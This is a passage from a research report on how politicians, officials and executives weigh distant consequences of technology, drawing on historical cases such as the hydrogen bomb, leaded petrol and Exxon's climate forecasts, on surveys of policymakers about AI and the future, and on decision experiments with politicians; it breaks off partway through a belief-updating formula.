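In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, Atomic Energy Commission chairman Lilienthal (1949) set out the five commissioners' views for Truman. They warned that as few as ten hydrogen bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, a question they hoped to answer soon, and they knew of no peaceful use for the technology. Three opposed development, including Henry Smyth, who pointed out that a decision not to build was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. David Collingridge later gave similar advice for handling uncertain technologies. Gordon Dean, on the other side, argued that renouncing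 the bomb would hand the Soviet Union a potential monopoly when Americans still knew too little about the weapon to judge its value.

The process did remarkably well on the first four parts of the test. Truman heard about the distant effects, with estimates and opposing arguments, from advisers he had appointed. It's less clear that any of this could have changed his mind. According to the historian Coffey's *Building the hydrogen bomb*, the Secretary of Defense sent Truman the military's favourable recommendation directly, bypassing the other two members of a special advisory committee. When all three met the president on 31 January 1950, he asked "What the hell are we waiting for?" and the meeting ended after seven minutes. Coffey concludes that Truman needed to look tough after a run of bad news. But Truman may still have thought the decision through, because he had received the commissioners'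 memorandum more than two months earlier.

Truman announced the decision the same day. The Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) said only that the AEC would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. He also ordered a review of American objectives in peace and war, which led to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. The officials who recommended the review had asked whether a programme to test the bomb's feasibility would prejudge the larger decisions. It appears to have done so, since Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort in early March, before the review reached him in April, according to The New York Review of Books.

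The United States exploded a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the first Soviet hydrogen bomb followed in August 1953 (Time, *The H-Bomb Delay*). Historians still disagree about whether American restraint would have changed anything. The weapons physicist Herbert York defended the advisers in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (Scientific American, 1975), arguing that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and caught up quickly, relying on powerful atomic bombs in the meantime. Coffey thinks the objections would have made no real difference, because the Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design that bomb, likewise wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a weakness.

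Sakharov's testimony suggests that a permanent ban was unlikely. York's argument still holds, because he asked what the United States would have lost by waiting, and his answer did not depend on Stalin's good will. Heeding the warning might have delayed these weapons by a few years at a modest military risk.

### Leaded petrol

The sellers of leaded petrol had already stopped selling it when officials met to discuss its danger, and no hostile power was involved. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which let manufacturers build more powerful and efficient ones. In October 1924, five workers who made the compound at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died after hallucinations and convulsions. Several cities and states banned the fuel. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference in Washington for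 20 May 1925.

Everyone there knew that lead was a poison and that concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill the people who handled it. They disagreed about the danger of the much smaller amounts that would come out of exhaust pipes for decades. That spring, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had predicted that poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly every driver would depend on the fuel before the public or the government noticed. Collingridge described the same problem 55 years later, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial disease at Harvard, doubted that anyone could control the hazard and urged the industry to look for a substitute.

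*A "Gift of God"?* (David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, 1985) describes the companies' response. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God" and said that the industry could not give it up because of mere fears. Robert Kehoe, the company's medical adviser, promised that the company would abandon the product if somebody demonstrated an actual danger. This put the burden of proof on critics who had neither the money nor the time to study a slow poison, while nobody had to prove that the fuel was safe over the long term.

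The conference ended after one day and left the question to a committee of experts, who had about seven months to study it. They examined 252 workers, including drivers and garage staff, and found no clear cases of poisoning from leaded gasoline. In January 1926 they reported that there were no good grounds for banning it. But they warned that wider use or longer experience could reveal chronic disease, and they asked the government to fund further study. The government did not carry out the long-term study. Ethyl resumed sales, and for the next four decades most research on the fuel came from Kehoe's laboratory, which the industry funded.

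The committee recorded its warning and correctly identified the weakness in its evidence, but no one had a duty to return to the question. A licence that expired after five years would have given Kehoe's employers a reason to pay for the missing study and given the critics another hearing.

This warning could probably have changed more than any other in this section. Sales of leaded petrol had stopped, relatively few cars needed it, and engineers already knew that blending alcohol into petrol also reduced knocking. Alcohol had drawbacks, including its cost and the amount each tank needed, and leaded fuel later gave Allied aircraft an advantage in the Second World War. But a government could have allowed leaded fuel for aircraft and banned it for cars. The United States did not begin to phase it out until the 1970s, and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell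 it for cars, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben (2022) estimated that childhood exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. They reconstructed much of that exposure from incomplete blood surveys, so the exact figure is uncertain.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to one that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him in 1971 to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on those that used DNA from animal viruses. As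 far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how research on recombinant DNA should proceed. They had almost no data on the risks, so they set stricter precautions for experiments they suspected were more dangerous. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, riskier work needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that would die outside them, and a few experiments had to wait. Some participants disliked any restriction. Lawyers at the meeting helped persuade them by explaining who might have to pay if somebody fell ill.

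The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding, but NIH could withhold grants from those who broke them. In this case, the people who noticed the danger also had the power to stop the research, and their warning changed what happened. Officials could also revise the guidelines, as Smyth had wanted for a decision on the hydrogen bomb, and they relaxed them substantially from 1979 as evidence came in.

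Paul Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists had carried out countless recombinant DNA experiments since the 1975 Asilomar meeting without a known hazard to public health. Containment may be part of the reason, but tests suggest that the original fears were exaggerated. In the late 1970s, NIH researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected as they would have from the virus itself.

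The precautions slowed some useful work. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard had to fly to Porton Down, a British germ-warfare laboratory, to find a facility secure enough for its experiments on the human insulin gene. Genentech, a company that made its insulin gene from chemicals and faced lighter rules, produced human insulin first, and its product was on sale in the United States from 1982. The precautions therefore probably delayed insulin only briefly.

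The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA limited it to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that year that scientists were making public policy in private. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that the scientists chose the risks they knew how to manage and left the public out of deciding which questions mattered. The narrow agenda helped the participants reach agreement in four days. But at the time, the Soviet Union was secretly setting up a programme to use the new genetics in weapons. A longer agenda at Asilomar probably would not have stopped that programme, but the omission shows that an orderly process can overlook the larger danger.

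### Exxon's climate projections

In 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon, told the company's top executives that burning fossil fuels, including the fuels Exxon sold, was probably warming the planet. In a written version the following year, he reported that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise average temperatures by about 2 to 3°C, and that humanity might have five to ten years before it faced hard decisions about energy. Exxon paid for serious research, which included fitting an oil tanker with instruments to measure carbon dioxide.

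Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes tested ExxonMobil's forecasts in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023). They collected temperature projections from internal documents and scientific papers that company scientists wrote between 1977 and 2003, converted the graphs into numbers, and compared each projection with the warming that followed. They first compared the change in temperature over time, then repeated the comparison allowing for differences between the predicted and actual build-up of greenhouse gases.

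Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method. On average, the scientists had projected warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C. Supran and colleagues also calculated an average skill score of between 67% and 75%, where 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming that temperatures would stay the same. The projections were about as good as those of academic and government scientists.

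The company's public position was very different. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil industry meeting in Beijing in 1997 that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. Exxon also belonged to an industry group that campaigned against limits on emissions. ExxonMobil denies hiding what it knew and points out that its scientists published their research. Supran and colleagues included such papers in their study, and they also counted some projections that Exxon's scientists had copied from outsiders. These points do not rebut the charge that executives had good forecasts from their own staff and told the public something else.

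Exxon therefore did well at identifying, estimating and recording a distant effect, but it fell short in arguing for the people who would live with the warming, whose losses the company would not bear. The research could still influence a particular investment. Lenny Bernstein, a former company climate expert, wrote in 2014 that Exxon became interested in the subject in 1981 because of Natuna, an Indonesian gas field that was about 70% carbon dioxide. The company worried about future regulation and about becoming a very large single source of emissions.

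If Exxon had produced less oil, its competitors would probably have sold more. Its political influence was harder to replace, and honest support for limits on emissions might have brought those limits about sooner, though no one knows how much sooner. The United States Senate voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining a climate treaty that exempted developing countries, so opposition went well beyond one company.

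### Nuclear power and the cost of caution

Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that people feared too much. Reactor accidents are sudden and frightening, while coal smoke kills people every day without drawing much attention. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear plants prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels. Each reactor that a country could have built safely but didn't therefore meant more deaths. Peter Lang (2017) estimated that additional reactors could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths if the rapid growth and falling prices of the 1960s had continued. That is an upper limit based on a generous assumption, since few industries keep up their early growth for half a century.

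American utilities cut their orders from about 40 reactors in 1973 to a handful in 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Electricity demand was growing more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, borrowing was expensive, and costs were already rising. People who blame caution for the decline point to regulators who changed the rules while plants were under construction, especially after the accident. Builders had to redo finished work and pay interest on their loans for years longer.

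Philip Eash-Gates, Magdalena Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that the cost of an American reactor's containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Safety rules accounted for only part of the increase, and falling productivity on building sites was another important cause. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) found that construction costs fell over time in South Korea, which suggests that rising costs were not inevitable. Their critics replied that the figures left out interest during construction. On this evidence, excessive caution explains some of the American slowdown, but nobody has reliably established how much.

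Germany is a cleaner test because its reactors were already built, so construction costs did not drive the decision to close them. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Angela Merkel's government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors and scheduled the rest for closure. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha (2022) used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened if the closed reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution. According to the economists, policymakers would have had to overestimate the risk or cost of an accident considerably to think the closures worthwhile.

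Merkel consulted an ethics commission, which supported phasing out nuclear power within a decade, so she had more to rely on than an immediate political reaction. But no organised group spoke for the people who would die from the additional coal smoke, just as none had spoken in 1925 for the children who breathed leaded exhaust. The government could have kept the reactors open longer and closed coal plants first.

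### The cases compared

| Decision | Who raised the long-term effect | Who decided | Weakest part of the weighing | Could the argument have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing an atomic bomb | Teller | Project leaders | Record: the best account of the threshold for stopping is a later memory | Yes, if the calculation had come out differently |
| Using it on Japan | Franck and six colleagues | Truman, advised by the Interim Committee | Power to change the decision | The bombing, yes; the arms race, probably not |
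| Building the hydrogen bomb | The AEC's advisers | Truman | Power to change the decision | Possibly a delay of some years |
| Selling leaded petrol | Henderson, Hamilton | Companies, with federal health officials' acceptance | Estimation: nobody did the long-term study | Very likely |
| Recombinant DNA | Pollack, Berg and other biologists | Scientists, then NIH | Identification: weapons and social effects were off the agenda | Yes, and it did |
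| Exxon and the climate | Black and other company scientists | Exxon's executives | Nobody had the duty to argue for those affected | Somewhat, through policy |
| Closing German reactors | Supporters of nuclear power | Merkel's government and parliament | Little weight on deaths from replacement coal | Yes |

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Knowing the outcome makes these warnings look more obvious than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this effect in 1975 by giving people a description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those he told about an outcome judged it more likely than people who had read only the description, even when that outcome had not happened. They also had trouble ignoring what he had told them. Unlike the health officials of 1925, a modern reader of Henderson's prediction knows what happened next.

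People also tend to remember the forecasts that came true and forget the others. A president who had followed every warning from good scientists would have made some serious mistakes. Franck and colleagues were about right on the Soviet bomb, but they also thought that without international control the United States might have to scatter its cities and factories across the countryside. Oppenheimer's committee doubted that the Soviet Union would have a hydrogen bomb within ten years, and it took less than four.

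Five famous technologies also can't show how often warnings are right. In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms and judged that only four were. That should make leaders slower to dismiss a warning as alarmism. But the list contained only cases that somebody had publicly complained about, and a product that a worried company dropped at the planning stage would rarely attract a complaint.

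The records are uneven because they became public in different ways. Governments declassified many of the nuclear papers after a few decades. Journalists and lawyers had to search for much of Exxon's material, and they did so because the company was under suspicion.

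## What officials and executives say in surveys and interviews

Surveys and interviews cover far more decision-makers than the archives do, but they include almost none of the people who run the leading AI companies. The officials and executives who do take part talk fairly openly about pressure, incentives and lack of time, but say much less about flaws in their own judgment.

### Policymakers on catastrophic risk

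Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020, for 30 to 80 minutes each. Some were civil servants for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies and civil society groups. All dealt with AI or biotechnology policy. The questions covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments handle them, and what prevents governments from doing better.

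Nathan and Hyams sorted the answers into four themes. The first was scepticism about existing arrangements, which interviewees from different fields and institutions thought inadequate. The second, "realism", covered the rivalries between states and the budget pressures that any reform has to survive. The third, "influence", covered interviewees' belief that one well-placed person can still make a difference. The fourth was "governance outside of government", as several interviewees placed more hope in scientists, research funders and investors than in state institutions.

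Several interviewees thought that governments act only after a disaster. In late 2019, a senior government adviser feared that the world would see the danger of pandemics only when it was too late, as had happened with the United States and terrorism in September 2001. The adviser was right about pandemics, and Covid-19 spread around the world within months. But governments sometimes act before a disaster, as the US government did when it issued its guidelines on recombinant DNA.

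Interviewees gave different reasons for political short-sightedness. An epidemiologist who had advised governments said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because each emergency looks like an unpredictable exception. A former government researcher blamed a lack of time and compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. More staff would ease lawmakers' workload but wouldn't solve the problem of agencies whose work nobody rewards.

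Elected politicians sometimes take no part in weighing long-term consequences. One interviewee described winning over a senior aide to a member of Congress. Together they changed a few words in a directive, and a significant sum went to ethics research on one kind of catastrophic risk. The interviewee said the member didn't really care about these issues or understand them. This influence depended on a personal contact that could be lost when the aide changed jobs.

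Nathan and Hyams recorded no new obstacles at the level of individuals, a category that would include flaws in people's thinking. Participants also didn't suggest new bodies to represent future generations unprompted. They mostly blamed the system around them and looked for remedies outside their own institutions. They may have been right, but this is also the most comfortable explanation for an insider. Nathan and Hyams found participants through trusted contacts and recommendations, which let them reach some very senior people but would have missed, for example, a finance minister who had never thought about the subject. They do not claim that the results hold for policymakers in general.

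### Finland's national policymakers

In November 2018, the political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Lauri Rapeli ran a much larger survey in Finland. They tried to reach about 3,500 people: every member of parliament, party officials in parliament, middle and senior government officials, and managers of the largest advocacy groups. They received 675 responses, or about 19%. According to *How can democracies become more future-oriented?* (Rapeli, 2021), the sample matched the wider group by gender and type of position.

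The table gives the percentage who agreed with some of the obstacles and remedies.

| | Politicians | Public officials | Advocacy groups | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Obstacles** | | | | |
| Hectic politics and a changing agenda | 82 | 80 | 74 | 80 |
| Complex problems and uncertain information | 66 | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| Personalised politics focused on social media | 75 | 70 | 76 | 72 |
| Short-sighted voters | 58 | 59 | 67 | 60 |
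| Short terms of government | 48 | 49 | 55 | 49 |
| **Remedies** | | | | |
| More evidence-based preparation | 80 | 80 | 67 | 79 |
| Better preparation of party programmes | 67 | 36 | 57 | 45 |
| More power for parliament's Committee for the Future | 46 | 26 | 24 | 31 |
| Appointing a commissioner for the future | 32 | 18 | 19 | 22 |
| Hearing citizens more, for example in panels | 30 | 18 | 14 | 20 |

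Finnish policymakers readily blamed social media for short-term policy, but short terms of government ranked last of nine obstacles, with about half of respondents agreeing that they did harm. This is some evidence against the common theory that the electoral calendar is the main cause of short-term policy. However, *Sustainable Policy-Making* (2022), the survey's record in Tietoarkisto, Finland's social science data archive, shows that respondents judged a series of suggested causes, so we can't tell from the percentages which causes they would have named unprompted. Officials also made up about two-thirds of the sample, so the overall results mostly reflect the views of people who never face an election.

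Respondents tended to prefer remedies that suited their own roles. Politicians were much keener than officials on strengthening party programmes and a parliamentary committee, and few people in any group wanted to hear more from citizens. Self-interest doesn't explain everything, because only 38% of the advocacy managers wanted a bigger role for organised interests, compared with 50% of politicians. Still, the most popular reform was better evidence, which would not reduce any group's power.

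Koskimaa and Rapeli also measured how much each person wanted politics to serve the future. One statement they used was that voters must be prepared to lower their standard of living if future generations need it. *When do You Want It?* (Rapeli, Bäck and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey of 1,906 Finnish citizens that included the same measure. Policymakers were more future-oriented than citizens, but most citizens also wanted to invest in future wellbeing.

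If both groups care about the long term, something else must explain short-term policy. Politicians may misjudge what voters want, as American state legislators did over disaster prevention. Or respondents may overstate their support, since they can agree that somebody should make sacrifices for future generations without giving up anything themselves. They might have answered differently if they had to name a tax they would raise.

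Sitra's *Futures Barometer 2025* (2025), from Finland's public innovation fund, reports that citizens and local decision-makers agree that local and regional decisions take too little account of long-term impacts. Only 18% of the decision-makers and 11% of citizens thought that the policymakers in their wellbeing services county, the regional body that runs health and social care, had inspiring visions for its future. It is unusual for people in office to be nearly as critical as the public, though they may have been judging their colleagues rather than themselves.

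### Legislators and experts on AI

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, asked elected members of US county, city and township governments what they expected from AI between 2025 and 2050, and then until 2100. They received 524 responses in 2022 and 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

The officials readily identified distant effects of AI, both good and bad. Across the two surveys, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance and 62% thought it would benefit American innovation. They were less sure about international affairs, and 26% answered "don't know" when asked about the risk of conflict. In 2022, they were almost evenly split on whether AI's overall effect until 2100 would be positive. A year later, 55% expected a negative effect and 22% a positive one.

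Officials' views about the rest of the century shifted so far in one year that they probably reflected the news more than careful estimates, though ChatGPT did give officials a real reason to reconsider. Among the officials, 52% said they did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI. Most also thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, so they had little reason to learn.

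In a YouGov poll published in Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% of British members of parliament were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt that they understood its implications for citizens and society.

State legislators have more power over AI than local officials, but they are harder to survey. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, January 2026) describes a survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Only 129 legislative offices took part, a response rate of about 2%. Of the respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. Almost all of them (96%) supported careful management of AI, a position few people would oppose.

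Agreement fell when the questions became more specific. Only 45% of respondents said they would support a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans favoured looser government oversight.

Jacobson and colleagues also examined how legislators handled bills. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. An early version required evidence that the software was free of bias. After objections, supporters dropped this requirement and kept only the rules on openness, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. Two years later, a Colorado bill on racial discrimination in insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote. Legislators may therefore have agreed on AI early on partly because they avoided the difficult questions.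 The researchers studied only bills that became law, so they could have missed proposals that failed for other reasons.

Both American surveys were conducted earlier than their publication dates suggest, and they record opinions from before most of today's AI systems existed. The shift between 2022 and 2023 shows how quickly such opinions can change.

European experts were more pessimistic about what governments would do than about what they should do. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey designed to bring out disagreements instead of forcing a consensus. Of the 203 people invited in 2024, 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. Each round included five policymakers from the European Commission and Parliament. Most of the other participants came from academia and think tanks, with two from industry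 in the first round and one in the second.

In the first round, 81% thought AI would probably develop too fast over the next decade for governments to keep up. The panel also compared what it wanted with what it expected:

| Possible development | Thought it desirable | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global governance of AI by the end of the decade | 86% | 28% |
| Severe restrictions on larger AI models within a few years, for safety reasons | 48% | 14% |

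Low expectations can be self-fulfilling, because an official who considers a treaty hopeless is unlikely to spend a year drafting one. To keep the European Union's AI Act relevant as technology changes, the panel rated enough money and staff for enforcement as more important than a carefully worded definition of AI. Each round had only about 20 people, so one person changes a result by roughly five percentage points. Ojanen and colleagues do not report the policymakers' answers separately, so the study is better evidence about advisers to European officials than about the officials themselves.

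### Finance chiefs

The best-known survey of executives offers stronger evidence because many of them admitted to something unflattering. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, asked 401 financial executives, mostly at American companies, what a company might do if it looked likely to miss its quarterly earnings target.

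About 80% said their company might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. About 55% said it might delay a new project to do so, even if this meant a small sacrifice in value. On a separate question, 78% said they would give up some value to make earnings smoother, though most would give up only a little. The 55% figure is the closer measure of willingness to sacrifice long-term value to meet a target, although people often quote the 78% for this.

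The executives said that investors would treat even a narrow miss as a sign of deeper trouble, and that the share price could fall sharply. If they were right, delaying a good project might have harmed shareholders less than a miss would have. Short-term pressure would still have changed a decision with long-term consequences, and the finance chief's personal patience would have made little difference.

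Only about a tenth of the executives contacted for the survey responded, and they predicted what their company would do rather than reporting a particular decision. The survey also followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when changing real spending may have seemed safer than adjusting the accounts. A private AI company has no published quarterly target to meet. A funding round or a rival's launch might create comparable pressure, but the survey is not evidence of that.

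*Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), by Itzhak Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, examines overconfidence in forecasting, a weakness that executives would be less likely to report. It uses ten years of surveys in which finance chiefs predicted the return on the American stock market. Each gave a low figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the real return would be lower, and a high figure, with a one-in-ten chance that it would be higher. If they had judged those chances correctly, the real return would have fallen between the two figures about 80% of the time, but it did so only 36% of the time.

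The executives thought they knew more than they did, so their ranges left out too many very good and very bad results. This kind of overconfidence is different from optimism. Those who were overconfident about the stock market tended to be overconfident about their own companies too, and their companies invested and borrowed more. A leader who makes the same mistake about a new technology would give too little weight to unlikely disasters and unlikely successes.

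The study contains more than 13,300 forecasts, but they are not fully independent. Hundreds of executives predicted the same return each quarter, so the crash of 2008 made many of them wrong at once. Still, the method avoids a basic problem with interviews, because the researchers could compare each forecast with the actual return instead of asking executives whether they were overconfident. The method works much less well for effects 30 years away.

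### Inside AI companies

Researchers know far less about how AI executives think. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, 2025) draws on tailored questionnaires sent to 12 people in universities, government, business and civil society in North America and Europe. It presents the respondents as fictional characters with real answers, but includes only ten of the promised twelve. Two of the ten work in business. One has spent a year designing rules for responsible AI at a large company, and the other is a data science executive. None of the ten is described as a company's chief executive.

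Mackenzie and colleagues say everyone in the study had considerable power over how organisations use AI, but one respondent, who develops policy at an AI research institute, reported having minimal influence there. The sample questionnaire covers influence, contacts and concerns about AI, but not how far ahead respondents look or what happens to warnings about distant effects, so it reveals little about how systematically they weigh long-term consequences.

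One senator said that society was not prepared "in any way" for AI's threats or opportunities. When lobbyists come to see him, he asks them who disagrees with them and why, and he discounts their views if they leave out a major objection. This is an easy way to hear both sides, but it can miss the people who will be affected in 30 years, because they have no lobbyists.

Other answers show why it is hard to take people at their word. Almost all the respondents said that outsiders could contact them, but the researchers doubted this in most cases. Those who said so included a civil servant who had refused to answer most of the questions and had asked for strict anonymity.

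*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, reports a survey of 51 experts, including staff at companies trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Nearly all agreed that such companies should assess risks before releasing a model. The experts were describing what companies should do, not how any company had reached a decision.

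For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues interviewed people responsible for ethics at technology companies. These employees struggled to get attention when everyone else was working towards a product launch. Their concerns were hard to express in the numbers that companies use to set goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising a problem could also put their careers at risk. These obstacles hinder the third part of the test, in which someone with the duty to do so argues for the people affected. The interviewees had that duty but often lacked the standing to make others listen.

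None of these studies includes the chief executives of frontier AI companies, and no published interview study appears to. Some AI company staff have spoken anonymously to journalists, but they can rarely say what a chief executive was thinking.

### The person and the office

Leaders' personal views may also matter less than these surveys suggest, because their positions limit what they can do. In *Focusing Capital on the Long Term* (2014), Dominic Barton and Mark Wiseman described a survey of more than 1,000 directors and senior executives around the world. When setting strategy, 44% used a time horizon of less than three years, but 73% thought it should be more than three. Many apparently planned over a shorter period than they thought they should.

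Politicians describe the same problem. Jean-Claude Juncker, a former president of the European Commission, reportedly said that leaders knew what to do but not how to get re-elected after doing it. This explanation is convenient for politicians because it shifts the blame for inaction to voters. The executives' answers have a similar weakness, since almost nobody would tell a researcher that companies should think less about the future.

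Answers are more credible when they could make the respondent look bad. Finance chiefs gain nothing by admitting that their companies would delay a good project to please investors, so the true share who would do so may be even higher than 55%. Finnish officials, however, can look admirable by saying they support sacrifices for future generations without having to make any, so true support is probably lower than reported.

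Self-selection is harder to correct for. People who care about the future are probably more willing to complete a questionnaire about it, which would make policymakers as a group look more far-sighted than they are. The same people may also be the most frustrated with their institutions, which would make those institutions look worse than they are. Matching a sample by gender and job, as the Finnish researchers did, does not remove either bias.

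None of these researchers matched individual leaders' answers to their decisions, though that comparison would help. Jacobson and colleagues came closest by comparing a survey of legislators with the history of real bills. For AI, a researcher could choose one model release and ask the chief executive and the safety staff separately which long-term effects they had discussed. The researcher would also need to see the documents they had in front of them at the time, which a company facing lawsuits has good reason to withhold.

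## What experiments show about how politicians, officials and managers choose

Experimenters can observe people's choices instead of relying on what they say about themselves. Most study students or online workers, but a few have recruited members of parliament, ministry staff and mayors.

### Members of parliament and citizens

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the same decision problems to serving politicians and ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Two of the researchers explain in Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018) that the politicians answered on tablets and laptops during hour-long interviews. The citizens answered online. There were four problems:

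- **Sunk costs.** A sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover. The government has put $500 million into loans for small businesses and has got back only $300 million or $450 million. Officials ask for another $100 million, which they predict will recover the shortfall and pay for itself.
- **Status quo.** One economic plan offers 3% growth with a 3% budget deficit, and the other offers 5% growth with a 5% deficit. The researchers chose at random which plan to describe as current policy, so if the description made no difference, about half of the participants would pick the current plan.
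- **Framing.** A disease threatens 600 people. Some participants chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone. Others chose between 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance that everyone would die, which is the same choice in different words.
- **Time.** A town can have a $10 million community centre in six months or a better-funded one in two years. The larger sum rises in steps from $11 million to $25 million, and participants say at each step whether they would wait.

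The results come from *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

| Problem | What the researchers measured | Politicians | Citizens | Number of politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Voted to extend the loans | 84% | 71% | 382 |
| Status quo | Kept the current plan | 67% | 64% | 377 |
| Framing | Gambled when the choice was about lives saved | 41% | 36% | 154 |
| Framing | Gambled when the choice was about deaths | 80% | 71% | 154 |
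| Time | Average sum that made waiting worthwhile | $14.31 million | $14.63 million | 211 |

The 13-point gap on the loan programme is the clearest difference between the two groups, but it may not be evidence of a sunk-cost error. Participants read that spending another $100 million would bring back $150 million or $300 million. Anyone who believed this should have voted yes, whatever the government had already lost. Among politicians, 81% voted to extend the programme after a $200 million loss and 86% after a $50 million loss, a difference small enough to be chance. If past losses had driven the votes, support should have been higher after the larger loss.

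Politicians may trust departmental forecasts more than citizens do. A general preference for public spending explains little of the result, because 81% of the politicians more opposed to government intervention also voted for the extension. The distinction matters for a minister deciding whether to keep funding a troubled technology, because she needs an independent forecast if she believes forecasts too easily, but somebody else should review the project if the problem is that she can't accept a loss.

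The framing result is more secure. Changing the wording shifted politicians' choices by 39 percentage points and citizens' by 35, so political experience did not visibly reduce the effect. Both groups took more risks to avoid a certain loss. By the same logic, an executive who sees a pause as the certain loss of her company's lead may accept a gamble that she would refuse if she saw the lead as a bonus.

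Politicians were about as impatient as everyone else. On average, they wanted $14.31 million in two years to give up $10 million in six months, which implies a discount rate of about 27% a year, far above the 3% and 7% that American regulators use. The true rate is probably somewhat lower, because the sums offered rose in large steps. The averages also leave out people who gave inconsistent answers, about 30% of the politicians and half of the citizens. Israeli politicians wanted roughly $2.6 million more than Belgian ones to wait, a larger difference than the one between politicians and citizens.

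Some participants also read that there would be an election during the wait. With an election coming, the sum politicians wanted rose by about $0.6 million, which could be due to chance, and the rise was larger among politicians with safe seats than among those who might lose. This is only weak support for Good Authority's report that politicians preferred immediate results especially strongly when they expected an election.

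The Belgian sample closely matched the parties' shares of seats, but in Canada the left-leaning New Democrats held a third of the seats and supplied 59% of the politicians in the second round of interviews. Even so, the study included hundreds of people who vote on laws, and they were no better than citizens at avoiding these errors. We therefore can't assume that elections will select people who reason unusually well about risk and delay.

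### How officials respond to new evidence

Leaders who weigh long-term consequences have to revise their estimates as evidence arrives. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured how well officials do this. Between 2017 and 2019 they recruited 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers.

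Participants first estimated how much an imaginary programme would raise school enrolment. They assigned probabilities to a range of possible results, which showed their best guess and how sure they were. Then they saw the results of two imaginary studies and estimated again. The researchers randomly varied how precise the studies were and whether their results were better or worse than the participant had expected.

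The change in a person's best guess can be written as:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

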